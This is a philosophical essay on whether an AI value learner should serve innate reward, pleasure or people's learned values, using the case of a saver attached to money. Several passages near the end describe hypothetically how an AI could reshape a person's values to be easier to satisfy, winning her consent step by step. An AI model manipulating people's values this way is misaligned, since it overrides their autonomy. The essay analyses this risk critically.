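Butlin proposes testing any set of values an AI might aim at by asking whether a life that scored highly on those values would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, of getting what one wants, or of several goods. Butlin uses a list of such goods as a rough check. The list includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities.

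Innate reward seems at first too narrow to account for what people value. Butlin counts food, sex and some social interactions as positive innate rewards, and injury and illness as negative ones. He thinks we have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships.

But he gives two reasons for optimism. First, social rewards may be hard to get in large amounts without real friends and family. If so, a high-reward life would contain good relationships as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering. Second, people seem to find learning itself rewarding. Psychologists have long argued that people explore, play and pursue goals without outside incentives, and some computer scientists explain part of this by treating progress in learning as a reward. A high-reward life would then also involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities, which were the goods most likely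 to be missing.

Both reasons depend on exactly what triggers the reward. If a friendly face and a warm voice are enough, a chatbot could supply social reward without friendship. A game that gets harder at the right rate could supply a steady sense of progress to someone who learns nothing else. An AI that searched for the most efficient source of reward would be likely to find such substitutes, so it isn't enough that the usual sources are good for us.

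Substitution is also a problem for the pursuits people care about most. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) objects that if innate reward is the real goal, science and love become mere means to it. Butlin's point about social reward partly answers this, because an AI couldn't recommend giving up friendship if nothing else gave as much reward. But it could still recommend replacing an old friend with a new one who was slightly better company. Most people would think this misses what they value about their friends.

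### Electrodes and the Experience Machine

Butlin's first reason for pessimism is that an animal's brain has to generate its own reward signal, whereas the agent in standard reinforcement learning receives reward from its environment. The computer scientist Andrew Barto therefore concluded that the theory's "agent" is something inside the mind, and that the rest of the brain and body belong to its environment. If so, a surgeon could give someone a high-reward life by implanting an electrode, and an AI that aimed at reward might recommend the operation.

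One could avoid this by defining rewards as outcomes in the world. Food would then count as a reward, but an electric current would not, whatever signal it produced. But the AI would need to know which outcomes count, and the brain has no direct access to outcomes. Its reward system responds to cues such as a taste or a face, and it would respond the same way to a good enough imitation.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an Experience Machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe they were making friends or writing a great novel. Many philosophers think such a life wouldn't be good, and Butlin thinks we should be wary of any target for AI that would give it a high score.

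A defender of innate reward could reply that our reluctance to enter the experience machine is a learned proxy. Children discover that real food fills them and imaginary food does not, so contact with reality could gain value the way a tone does when it comes before food. That lesson would no longer hold in the machine. But the defender could dismiss any intuition against the theory in the same way, and then it's hard to see what could show that a high-reward life was bad.

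The thought experiment isn't decisive, though. People may refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. Someone who discovered they had always lived in it might not want to leave.

Real choices about drugs provide more evidence. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, notes that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their reward function would score taking it as good. He attributes this to people evaluating plans with their learned value function, which can disagree with reward. Some people also alter the reward itself. Those with a drinking problem, for instance, may take disulfiram, which makes them feel ill if they drink.

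These people may just be planning well, since people with addictions often lose their health, work and friends, and so may get less reward in the long run. That would explain why they refuse heroin, but not why someone would refuse a safe electrode that worked for life, as many people probably would.

### One reward function or several?

Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function to find. Psychologists widely accept that the brain learns values through more than one system, and these systems may not all respond to the same rewards. If one responds to sweetness and another to nourishment, an AI still has to decide which to serve. Reinforcement learning could also be the wrong model of how people learn what to value, in which case there might be no reward function at all.

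Even in theory, goals don't always reduce to a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a person's or a machine's goals must meet before maximising one total of reward can express them, and people's goals might not meet them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that pursuing a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. For example, a person can't make up for a week without sleep by eating more. A single reward function can represent this if it accounts for the body's state, but an AI that recorded a fixed number for each outcome would get the person's needs wrong.

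Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither the reward of outcomes nor the expected value of actions is a complete account of a person's values. If that is right, an AI that looked through the saver's learned values to her rewards would miss something even if it measured both perfectly.

### Aiming at pleasure

An AI could aim at pleasure instead. In 1997 Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin revived this idea in economics by distinguishing two meanings of utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and *experienced utility* is how good or bad each moment feels. They calculate the total utility of an episode by adding up the experienced utility of its moments.

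There is reason not to rely on people's choices to infer what they value. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have remembered how the pain ended better than how long it lasted. An AI that learned from their choices would conclude that they preferred more pain.

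Aiming at pleasure also deals well with cases where "wanting" diverges from "liking". If a Parkinson's patient feels driven to gamble but gets little pleasure from it, the AI would give the urge itself no weight. The AI would compare how the saver feels on a trip with how she feels when she sees her balance grow. If the balance gives her more pleasure over the year, she should stay at home.

*Contra hard moral anti-realism* gives an informal version of the same view, in which values begin as rules of thumb that reliably improve how life feels in the long run. On this view, someone who values an achievement for its own sake may have mistaken a means to good experiences for an end. The essay adds that pursuing pleasure directly is often a bad strategy, so an AI that accepted this might still encourage people to keep many of their learned values.

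However, pleasure may also be a proxy, as Dayan's account of "liking" suggests. If so, anyone who looks through money to pleasure has no obvious reason to stop at pleasure. A hedonist can reasonably answer that pleasure matters because of how it feels, but this gives up the idea that an AI should serve whatever underlies our proxies. The violinist could likewise say that music matters to her, regardless of what taught her to love it.

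The Experience Machine is an even more direct objection to hedonism, since the machine could provide as much pleasure as anyone wanted. Butlin points out that the link between pleasure and reward is uncertain. Life in the machine would be highly rewarding if pleasure simply is reward, but this doesn't follow if pleasure is only one kind of reward, or only a signal of it. Butlin's later talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad. If so, pleasure would be about something other than itself, and could represent a thing as good when it isn't.

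### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx similarly argues that people expect reward to play two incompatible roles. It has to be both a simple, innate signal that the brain can learn from and what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. Food and pain can produce simple signals, but they don't explain well what a scientist or a parent is trying to achieve. If we instead define reward as reaching one's acquired goals, we can't explain how anyone learned those goals, because learning them would already have required something to aim at.

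His solution, *evidentialism*, separates the two jobs. The mind tries to estimate a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*, and reward signals are evidence about it. He compares this to judging an object's distance. The pattern of light on the retina changes our estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

This would explain why people don't want the electrode. A signal that someone has manufactured is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who knows where it came from can discount it. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't tamper with its own reward, since it would only be deceiving itself.

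The comparison with illusions also shows a limit of evidentialism. Two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them the same length. Likewise, a patient who knows that a drug caused an urge to gamble may still feel the urge and act on it. The rats that came to work for a light after laser stimulation had no way of knowing that the signal was artificial. So evidentialism is a better description of how a well-informed, rational agent would behave than of how animals and people always behave.

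In the formal version, a parameter θ (theta) that the agent never observes sets the basic value u of each step from one situation to the next. The agent updates its estimates using a signal it receives after each step. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value.

The signal doesn't need to be perfect. De Font-Reaulx notes that the ordinary temporal-difference rule still arrives at the right values if the signal is correct on average for every step:

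average signal for a step = u(step)

Suppose a meal has a basic value of 3, and the signals it produces are 5, 1, 4, 2 and so on. Each is wrong, but the errors cancel out, and the estimate approaches 3 if the agent gradually reduces its learning rate. (The proof also assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each situation, which would be impossible in a world as varied as ours.)

### When the signal always misleads

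The guarantee fails if the signal is wrong in the same direction every time. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose a sugary drink has a basic value of −1 and always produces a signal of 5. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, the agent's estimate is 1 after one drink, 1.8 after two and about 4.46 after ten. Experience has therefore increased the estimate's error from 1 to more than 5.

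In Dayan's model, a later signal from the gut corrects the value suggested by the sweet taste. Without that signal, the agent needs other evidence. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. The person hasn't tasted anything new, but knows enough to conclude that the taste is misleading.

An AI watching from outside has a harder task because it can't tell from the signals alone whether a signal of 5 accurately reflects a basic value of 5 or overstates a basic value of −1 by 6. Similarly, it can't separate a person's values from their errors using behaviour alone. The AI would already have to know that health is what matters to conclude that sugar misleads us.

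Evidentialism doesn't supply this knowledge. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that strengthens or weakens motivation, and says it is a separate question whether anything in the world makes our estimates of it accurate. He imagines Kurt, who aims at holiness in everything he does. We can explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy, but it is much less clear how an AI should help him.

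### Learning about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell made a similar proposal in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They start from everyday remarks, such as someone saying they had expected to want a thing but were disappointed when they tried it. People talk as though they have beliefs about their own values and those beliefs can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward is our evidence for these beliefs.

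Their example is a man who eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them. He then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. When someone tells him that they're healthy, his opinion of them rises again, though he has received no new reward. Finally, he reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, so he would have felt disgusted whatever his values were, and he partly discounts the disgust.

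Lorell compares this to finding the pavement wet, which is a sign of rain, but a much weaker one if you know that the sprinklers were on. The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man starts with a 30% suspicion that eating escamoles conflicts with his values. If he would feel disgust 90% of the time when there was a conflict and 10% of the time when there wasn't, his disgust should raise the suspicion to 79%. But if the built-in aversion means that he would feel disgust 99% of the time with a conflict and 90% of the time without one, the suspicion should rise only to 32%.

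This nearly reverses the original argument for aiming at innate reward, which treats innate reactions as fundamental. Wentworth and Lorell see a reaction being built in as a reason to discount it. They can't apply this to every reaction, because our enjoyment of company and dislike of pain presumably have built-in causes too, and discounting them all would leave hardly any evidence about our values.

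Wentworth and Lorell claim that "reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values." A reader responded with the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to and never does, and suggested that hurting people might still be one of the sadist's values, outweighed by others. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they didn't have this kind of trade-off in mind. On their account, the sadist could conclude that the enjoyment isn't evidence of a value at all. Most of us would want an AI to treat the sadist accordingly, but the sadist needs some reason to discount the enjoyment and trust the reluctance, which may also be the product of past rewards and punishments.

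Their follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, says that human values are "fictional" in the sense that we can have beliefs about them but can observe them only through our reward signals. This makes it harder to say what would make a signal misleading. We can check a claim about Harry Potter against the books, but if reward signals are our only evidence about our values, we can check a signal only against other signals and what we infer from them.

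### What becomes of the saver's money

The four views differ on what her attachment to money is. De Font-Reaulx, Wentworth and Lorell describe minds and don't say what a value learner should aim at, so the last column is an extension of their views.

| View | What her attachment to money is | What an AI would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | An estimate of the food, company and other rewards that money brings | Those rewards |
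| Experienced pleasure | A means to feeling good, or a pull without pleasure | How she feels from moment to moment |
| De Font-Reaulx | An estimate of basic value | Whatever basic value the evidence supports |
| Wentworth and Lorell | A belief about her own values | The values that the belief is about |

De Font-Reaulx thinks all of a person's motives, including her desire for money, are attempts to estimate the same quantity, so money is neither simply a means nor simply an end for her. His earlier essay, *Two notions of a goal*, calls the things a person has learned to pursue *target states* and the quantity behind them a *success metric*. It responds to Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay associated with shard theory. Shard theory, like Sotala, gives learned values a much larger role. De Font-Reaulx agrees that agents don't usually pursue reward itself, but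 he thinks a creature that never stops learning needs some common measure of success to weigh what it wants now against the chance of discovering something better.

De Font-Reaulx, commenting on *Reward Function Design* as paul dfr, suggested to Byrnes that a reward signal could be either what an agent is trying to maximise or only evidence of it. Byrnes replied that a reward function is just whatever occupies a particular place in a learning algorithm, and that whether the trained agent knows or cares about it depends on the algorithm. He thought neither description fitted how people feel about their innate drives. He seems right that we can't work out what people are trying to achieve from the word "reward". De Font-Reaulx's distinction still matters for a value learner, which has to decide whether a strong reward signal is itself what it should produce more of.

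In the same comment, he argued that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate should be reluctant to do anything irreversible, in case it later finds it was wrong about what is valuable. The same reasoning applies to an AI that is unsure what the saver's attachment to money is worth. It could suggest one of the trips she keeps turning down and see what she thinks of it afterwards, but it shouldn't persuade her to put the money into something she can't get out of.

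## The case for respecting acquired values

An AI could also accept the saver's love of money as one of her values. She now wants the balance itself, and on this view the AI doesn't need to ask what money once did for her, just as it doesn't need to ask how she first met her friends.

### From a means to a part of happiness

John Stuart Mill discussed almost the same case in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He thought happiness was the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to desire so much else. He pointed out that money in itself is no better than a pile of shiny stones and is worth only what it buys. Yet people often want to own it more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their other desires fade. Mill attributed this to association. Because money helps people get nearly everything else they want, they come to want it for itself, and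 it becomes part of their happiness, as music or health can.

Mill approved of this. He thought life would offer few sources of happiness if people could enjoy only what they enjoyed from the start, and that acquired pleasures can last longer and fill more of a life. But he accepted the love of money, power or fame only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness, whereas he thought people should cultivate the love of virtue as far as they can. The saver harms nobody and gives up only some trips, so she is probably within this limit.

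In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that Mill had contradicted himself. Mill argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, but then admitted that people desire money for itself. If happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain, as Mill says elsewhere, money can cause happiness but can't be part of it.

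This difference matters in practice for an AI. Suppose the saver's bank failed, and the AI could show her false bank statements for the rest of her life without her ever needing the money. The statements would give her what she wants if that is the pleasure of watching the balance grow, but if she wants the money itself, she has lost it and the AI is deceiving her. Someone who thinks the AI should respect her acquired value presumably means her desire for the money, which is hard to reconcile with Mill's hedonism.

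Mill also claimed that desiring a thing is the same as finding the idea of it pleasant. The gambling of the Parkinson's patients, which their medication caused, is evidence against this, at least for urges. Mill did accept that people sometimes act from habit against their considered preference, and he denied that a habit gives us any reason to think its object is good in itself.

### Motives that outlive their causes

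The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar claim in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) without tying it to happiness. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then continue without them, just as a tree no longer feeds on the seed it grew from. He called a motive's remaining connection with its origin "historical, not functional".

Allport describes a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, later became a rich banker, and now longs for the sea more than ever. He also describes a workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money, and a miser who may have learned thrift when he was poor and grows more miserly after the need has gone.

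These examples are persuasive but not conclusive, because other rewards could be sustaining the motives. The sailor may always have enjoyed the sea, and the workman may feel proud of his work. Allport also cites experimental evidence that behaviour can outlast its cause. In one study, a researcher irritated rats' ears with a chemical, and the rats still made many more cleaning movements than usual when a microscope showed no irritation left. In industry, workers who had sped up in return for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended. But habits can also outlast their causes, and it would be implausible to conclude that the rats had come to value cleaning their ears.

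William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to a few instincts, had raised a good objection to an earlier version of the idea. If practising something can turn it into a motive, the skills we practise most should motivate us most, yet few people walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill becomes a motive only while it is unfinished. A learner is eager to master driving, but loses interest once it is easy. Art, science and love are never finished, so they continue to motivate people. The same reasoning applies to a bank balance, which can always grow. If Allport is right, someone who saves towards a fixed sum should lose interest when she reaches it, unless she sets a new target.

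Allport was explaining motives, not defending them. His examples also include phobias, an alcoholic's cravings that returned every three weeks in confinement, and a prisoner who comes to love his shackles. A motive can therefore be independent of its origin and still not deserve respect.

### Does its origin discredit a value?

One argument for respecting acquired values is that we would have to reject almost all our values if learning a value through reward discredited it. The saver would have to give up her love of money, and the rest of us might have to give up our attachment to justice, to our work and to particular people. Even someone who wants an AI to look past learned proxies is probably motivated by honesty or concern for others, which approval and blame helped to teach.

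Anyone who discards a value because its cause had nothing to do with its goodness would have to discard innate rewards too, since they came from natural selection. Keeping innate rewards requires some other reason to think they matter, such as how pain feels, and a defender of acquired values can then give the same kind of reason for friendship or music.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that learning a value through reward isn't enough to discredit it. Some learning histories could still discredit the values they produce. Every bathroom scale is set at a factory, but we have good reason to doubt the readings of one that was set wrongly. The argument also assumes that conditioning produced most of what people care about. Rigoli's evidence that means become ends is much stronger for rats than for people, so we don't know how many human values would be discredited if learning through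 reward were enough to discredit them.

### Concepts and the feelings attached to them

To respect acquired values, an AI needs to know what form they take. Sotala argues that a list of preferences isn't enough, because it records what people choose and leaves out why. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, without limit. After the invention of aeroplanes, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. Landowners lost almost nothing they cared about, but an AI that had recorded the old rule and not the reasons for it couldn't have worked that out.

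Sotala proposes instead that a value is a concept that groups together situations that have led to reward. Suppose one situation brings reward and four others each lead to it in a single step. A learner benefits from treating those four as the same kind of thing, so it should develop a concept that covers them. Sotala points to an AI that learned to play Atari games and came to represent positions of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked different on the screen. For the saver, the four situations might be having cash, a full larder, steady work and no debts, which the concept of "being secure" could cover.

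The brain may record how valuable a concept is partly as a feeling about it. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power helped predict support for it, even after controlling for people's general outlook. Feelings also spread backwards from an outcome, as values do under the temporal-difference rule. Someone afraid of snakes may begin to dread the zoo, and then any invitation that could lead there.

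Sotala calls a value intrinsic if the person would still hold it after losing the reward that first produced it, and instrumental if it would then lose its appeal. This test is much like outcome devaluation. If the state guaranteed the saver everything that money could buy, and she still loved her balance, money would be an intrinsic value for her. But her attachment might also be a cached value that had not yet faded. The test would have to run long enough to tell the two apart, and Sotala doesn't say how long that is.

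Sotala would give priority to what people "like" over what they only "want", because "wanting" without "liking" seems closer to an unwelcome compulsion. Sotala considers this a preliminary conjecture. It works well for the Parkinson's patients, but less well for a woman who nurses a difficult parent, gets little pleasure from it and thinks it is the most important thing she does. The meaning of "liking" has also broadened, since a rat licking its lips at sugar tells us little about how warmly someone feels towards honesty.

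A value learner built on this proposal would first learn what a particular person finds rewarding. That might include food, the absence of pain, various emotions and moral intuitions, and perhaps competence, autonomy and closeness to others. It would then map the person's concepts, along with the feeling attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. When it was unsure about a new situation, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it, and so how much they would come to value it. This step is risky because it counts in favour of any situation the person would grow fond of.

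Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against wishes they endorse.

### A drive for juice

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a more mechanical account of how reward builds values. It describes a person's values as a collection of learned drives, or shards, each of which influences decisions only in some situations.

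In their main example, a baby tastes juice, and the sweetness activates simple, innate reward circuits. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity came just before it, such as the impulse to grab a juice pouch. The baby later learns to move around to find a pouch, and later still to think about where one might be. By then the baby has a drive that becomes active when juice might be available and favours plans that lead to it.

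Reward created the drive to seek juice, but the drive favours juice itself. Supporters of the theory use this to explain why few people would want an electrode in the brain's reward centres, since a life attached to one contains no juice, friends or work. One critic replied that billions of people do something similar with video games and social media, and that the theory ought to explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. Supporters can point to differences in genes and early experience, but the theory isn't precise enough to predict who will become addicted.

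The salt experiment looks like another problem, because nothing had ever rewarded those rats for approaching salt. Pope answered in a 2023 interview with AXRP that a rat's genes supply a predictor of salty tastes. As the rat learns what leads to that taste, the predictor connects an inborn need to what the rat knows about the world, and a salt shortage can then make the lever attractive. This explanation seems plausible, but it means that some drives don't come from a history of reward.

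If shard theory is right, the AI will probably get different answers from the saver depending on when it asks. Her attachment to money may be strongest when she sees a price, and hardly active when a friend shows her photographs of a beach. The AI can't use the theory to decide which answer to trust. Pope says values differ from other learned tendencies mainly because other people, and the person herself on reflection, endorse them. For example, a programmer who wants to remain a good person wouldn't mind a pill that made a different programming language her strongest.

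### Genes and deliberate plans

*The heritability of human values*, an essay from 2022, objected that shard theory treats people too much like blank slates. A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins found that, on average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation between people in a trait, while growing up in the same home typically had a negligible effect. For political values, the genetic share is about 40%. These figures describe differences between people in the populations studied, not how much of any one person's politics is due to genes.

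Pope told AXRP that he expects roughly half of the variation in most traits to be genetic, and that genes can cause this variation by changing what people find rewarding. Someone born with a strong response to sugar will probably learn to like more kinds of dessert. Someone who finds awe especially rewarding might become religious, even though no gene specifies prayer. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* added that inborn rewards change as people develop, as sex drive does at puberty, so genes can keep influencing people after birth.

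These replies make shard theory compatible with the twin studies, mostly because it never predicted any particular level of heritability. The small effect of a shared home is harder to reconcile with shard theory and with the idea that parents' praise teaches people their values. If praise did this, siblings should resemble each other more than they do. The rewards that shape values would have to come mostly from outside the home or affect each child differently.

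The same essay discusses what an AI should do if a person's values differ from those it would predict from her genes and relatives. She might have rejected her inherited tendencies after reflection, or propaganda might have changed her. The mismatch doesn't show which happened. And if a value's origin doesn't discredit it, then inheriting a value doesn't make it more authentic.

Another essay, *Shard Theory*, argues that the theory leaves out too much to be true of humans. Conditioning is only one form of learning. A student can decide to concentrate on a dull lecture, and a dieter who reaches for juice can stop and take water instead. It argues that most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from what others tell or show them.

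Supporters of shard theory can treat the wish to be healthy as another shard that keeps the dieter away from the sweet shop. This saves the theory but makes it harder to test, since any influence on a decision could count as a shard. The objection matters for a value learner because people can revise a plan when they learn it rests on a mistake. If the saver keeps her money because her father told her that banks always cheat old people, an AI could respect her and still tell her that he was wrong.

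### Goals that produce reward

The accounts so far all begin with reward and explain how people acquire goals from it. Juechems and Summerfield, whose puzzle about the taste of an apple came up earlier, suggested in 2019 that goals also produce reward. On their proposal, a brain keeps track of where it is and where it wants to be, and what counts as rewarding is getting closer. In the simplest version,

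reward = distance to the goal before − distance to the goal after

Suppose the saver is aiming for £100,000 and has £90,000. A transfer of £1,000 is rewarding because it reduces the distance to her target from £10,000 to £9,000. Once she has £100,000, further transfers stop being rewarding unless she raises the target, say to £110,000. This would provide a mechanism for Allport's unfinished projects. It would also mean that an AI could find no more basic reward behind the saving, because the reward now comes from the goal of having the money.

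De Font-Reaulx's objection applies here, because learning this goal would have required an earlier one, which would have required one before that, and so on. The regress can end in goals that nobody has to learn, such as keeping warm and fed. As Allport thought, those goals would then have helped create later ones without remaining their purpose.

This stops the regress but doesn't explain why people acquire some goals rather than others, or how they choose between them. A young woman with the goals of warmth and food could have acquired many others, and something made money a better candidate than stamps. When two goals conflict, she can't work out how much money a week with her sister is worth from her progress towards each goal separately, so it seems she also needs some common standard.

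### The options a person sees

A value learner could also miss values that show up in how someone divides up her options. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She sincerely rejects the dietary laws, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She might choose a different meal if she asked whether to have something spicy instead.

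A designer can work out from an artificial agent's goal how it should divide up its options, so the division needn't be a value of its own. A robot that trims the hedges of a maze needs to represent their height, while a robot that only has to find the exit can use a floor plan. Aronowitz argues that human divisions don't come from current goals in this way. In one study, French speakers watching a film tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, but German speakers didn't, apparently because the two languages describe motion differently. Aronowitz concludes that if divisions have their own causes and still affect what people do, they are part of what people value and not just a sign of it.

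Aronowitz would therefore call Masha ambivalent. She could drop the old question or take it as a reason to return to some of what she gave up, and neither choice would simply correct an error. An AI that planned her meals and quietly stopped asking about meat and dairy would be making that choice for her.

The evidence that old values survive in this way is indirect. Aronowitz infers their survival from how slowly memories change, and knows of no experiment that has looked for them. Masha may also just have a mental habit, like someone who still reaches for the old light switch after a room has been rewired. If she is never uneasy when the AI drops the question, it would be odd to insist that part of her still cares.

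### When someone else creates the value

If the options people see can shape what they value, whoever arranges those options has some power over their values. Companies already use this power for profit. If an AI should respect anything that conditioning has taught people to want, then an advertiser who makes people crave a drink has benefited them by selling it, and an app that trains people to want its notifications should send more. An AI could shape people's values far more skilfully than companies do, and could create whichever values were easiest to satisfy and then satisfy them.

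*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. The usual model of a decision has a single reward function. This one has a whole family of them, written

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ (theta) stands for the values a person has at the time, and R is how good those values make it to go from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The same step can be good by one set of values and bad by another, and the AI's actions can change which set the person has.

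Suppose a woman gets 5 units of value from each week in which an AI arranges walks for her (the numbers here are invented). The AI could instead spend two weeks getting her interested in a collecting game, and those two weeks would be worth nothing to her. She now values a week of the game at 1, but after those two weeks she would value it at 9. The table shows what ten weeks are worth by different standards.

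| Whose judgement counts | Ten weeks of walks | Two weeks of persuasion, then eight of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 50 | 8 |
| Hers in each week | 50 | 72 |
| Hers at the end | 50 | 72 |

An AI that tries to satisfy the values she has each week will create the new taste, and if it asks her at the end, she will say it did the right thing. Judging by her values at the start prevents this. But if the new taste were for the violin instead of the game, the numbers could be exactly the same, and an AI that judged by her starting values would never suggest a lesson. It might even discourage her if she decided to take one herself.

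A more cautious AI could act only when the old and new values agree. Suppose the new values would make a week of walks worth only 2. The walks would then total 20 and the game 72 by her new values, but 50 and 8 by her old ones, so the AI could not arrange either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that all of them may either allow undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing alignment methods can systematically reward questionable influence.

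A defender of acquired values can answer that respecting a value doesn't give anyone the right to create it. A friend can buy a whisky lover a good bottle without approving of advertisements that target teenagers. This is a fair reply about values people already have, but it doesn't help an AI that can't avoid influencing people. Even the order in which it lists their options may affect what they come to like.

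Sotala would have the AI judge its own conduct by a person's values. It mustn't rewrite the person's mind if they wouldn't approve. Many people have learned to value their independence, so respecting all their acquired values includes respecting that one. Sotala would let the AI nudge someone towards values that are easier to satisfy, but only if the person, judging by their present values, would approve of the nudging.

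The weakness of this rule is that the AI could get her consent in small steps. It could propose a slight change that she approves of, then ask her slightly changed self to approve the next. After fifty steps she might have values she would have rejected at the start. The AI could check every step against the values she had before the first step, but that would again count against the violin.

Inferring people's values from innate reward or pleasure instead wouldn't avoid manipulation either, since it could lead an AI to recommend the electrode. But manipulation is a more pressing objection to respecting acquired values, because any company with an app can pair a sound with a reward several times a day, while few can implant electrodes.

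Learning a value through reward doesn't discredit it, but the defender has to concede that it may matter who supplied the rewards and what they stood to gain. Suppose the saver's bank had designed its statements to make customers love watching their balances grow, because it profits from money they never withdraw. Her attachment would feel the same and lead to the same behaviour. An AI that knew about the design should at least tell her before it helps her turn down another trip, and it would learn more about what she values from her reaction than from another year of deposits.

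## Tests for separating an acquired value from an error

An AI that respects some learned proxies and corrects others needs a way to tell them apart. One possible test is outcome devaluation, which shows whether someone keeps pursuing a thing after the reward behind it has lost its value, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same result.

### Two readings of persistence

An animal that keeps working after its food reward loses its value may have come to care about something new, or it may be acting without caring about the result. Rigoli concludes that rats have come to value a light for itself when they still work for it after an experimenter has spoiled the food it signalled. But when rats keep pressing a lever after the food it earned has been spoiled, researchers who study habits conclude that the rats are not pursuing a goal.

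The saver might also keep saving for either reason if nothing she could buy were worth having. The AI would have to change something else to find out which reason it was.

| Change | If she saves out of habit | If she wants the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing she could buy is worth having | She keeps saving | She keeps saving |
| A cap stops transfers from raising the balance | She keeps making them for a while | She stops |
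| Her bank closes | She probably stops | She finds another bank |

The unpublished philosophy draft *Liking versus Wanting* suggests another sign. It points out that people are rarely upset when something interrupts a habit, whereas someone who can't get a drug they crave may become very anxious. The craving is also flexible, since a person who can't inject the drug will snort it.

A craving for a drug passes all of these checks, because the person is pursuing the drug as an end. The checks can distinguish an end from a habit, but an AI can't use them to decide whether a given end is one of the person's values. Economists and philosophers have suggested four ways to decide this. An AI could look for a fault in the process behind the behaviour, set aside choices made under suspect conditions, ask whether the person would still have the desire if they knew all the facts, or ask whether the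 person endorses the desire.

### A hot mode and a cold mode

*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) treats some drug use as a mistake caused by a faulty process. In its model, a person decides in one of two modes. In the cold mode, she considers every option and foresees all the consequences. In the hot mode, which drug cues can trigger, she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. The cue changes her attention but not her preferences.

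She starts each period in the cold mode and chooses between going out, where cues are common, staying in, where they are rarer, and entering a clinic, where she can't get the drug. The more she has used the drug, the more likely a cue is to trigger the hot mode. If she goes out or stays in and means to abstain, the period is worth

u + p × (b − C)

where u is its worth without the drug, p is the chance that a cue triggers the hot mode, b is the pleasure of the drug, and C is what taking it costs her later. Suppose that b is 4 and C is 20, and that u is 10 if she goes out and 8 if she stays in. The clinic is worth 5 after its fee. In this simplified example, with invented numbers, only p changes as she becomes more addicted.

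| Stage | Chance of hot mode (out, in) | Going out | Staying in | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10%, 2% | 8.4 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Middle | 30%, 5% | 5.2 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Late | 60%, 30% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 5 |

In the cold mode, a drug user would never choose the drug, but early on she goes out and takes it a tenth of the time. Later she stays in, and eventually she pays for a clinic, although her preferences never change. An AI that inferred her values only from how often she took the drug would have trouble explaining why she pays to keep herself from taking it.

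Bernheim and Rangel argue that this fits research on addiction and self-control. In 2000, 70% of smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% tried to, stopping for at least a day, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. Surroundings matter too. Soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young addicted men, perhaps because they met fewer reminders of the drug at home. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, children waited longer for a better treat if the experimenter covered the lesser one.

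This evidence supports the claim that cues and attention affect self-control. It is weaker evidence that preferences stay the same during a craving, which the welfare rule depends on. The rule is to judge every outcome by the preferences that guide the cold mode. It doesn't make all drug use an error, because someone for whom b is greater than C would choose the drug even in the cold mode. Oddly, though, the model supports a subsidy in some circumstances even though people consume too much, because a tax takes money from people in the hot mode without stopping them.

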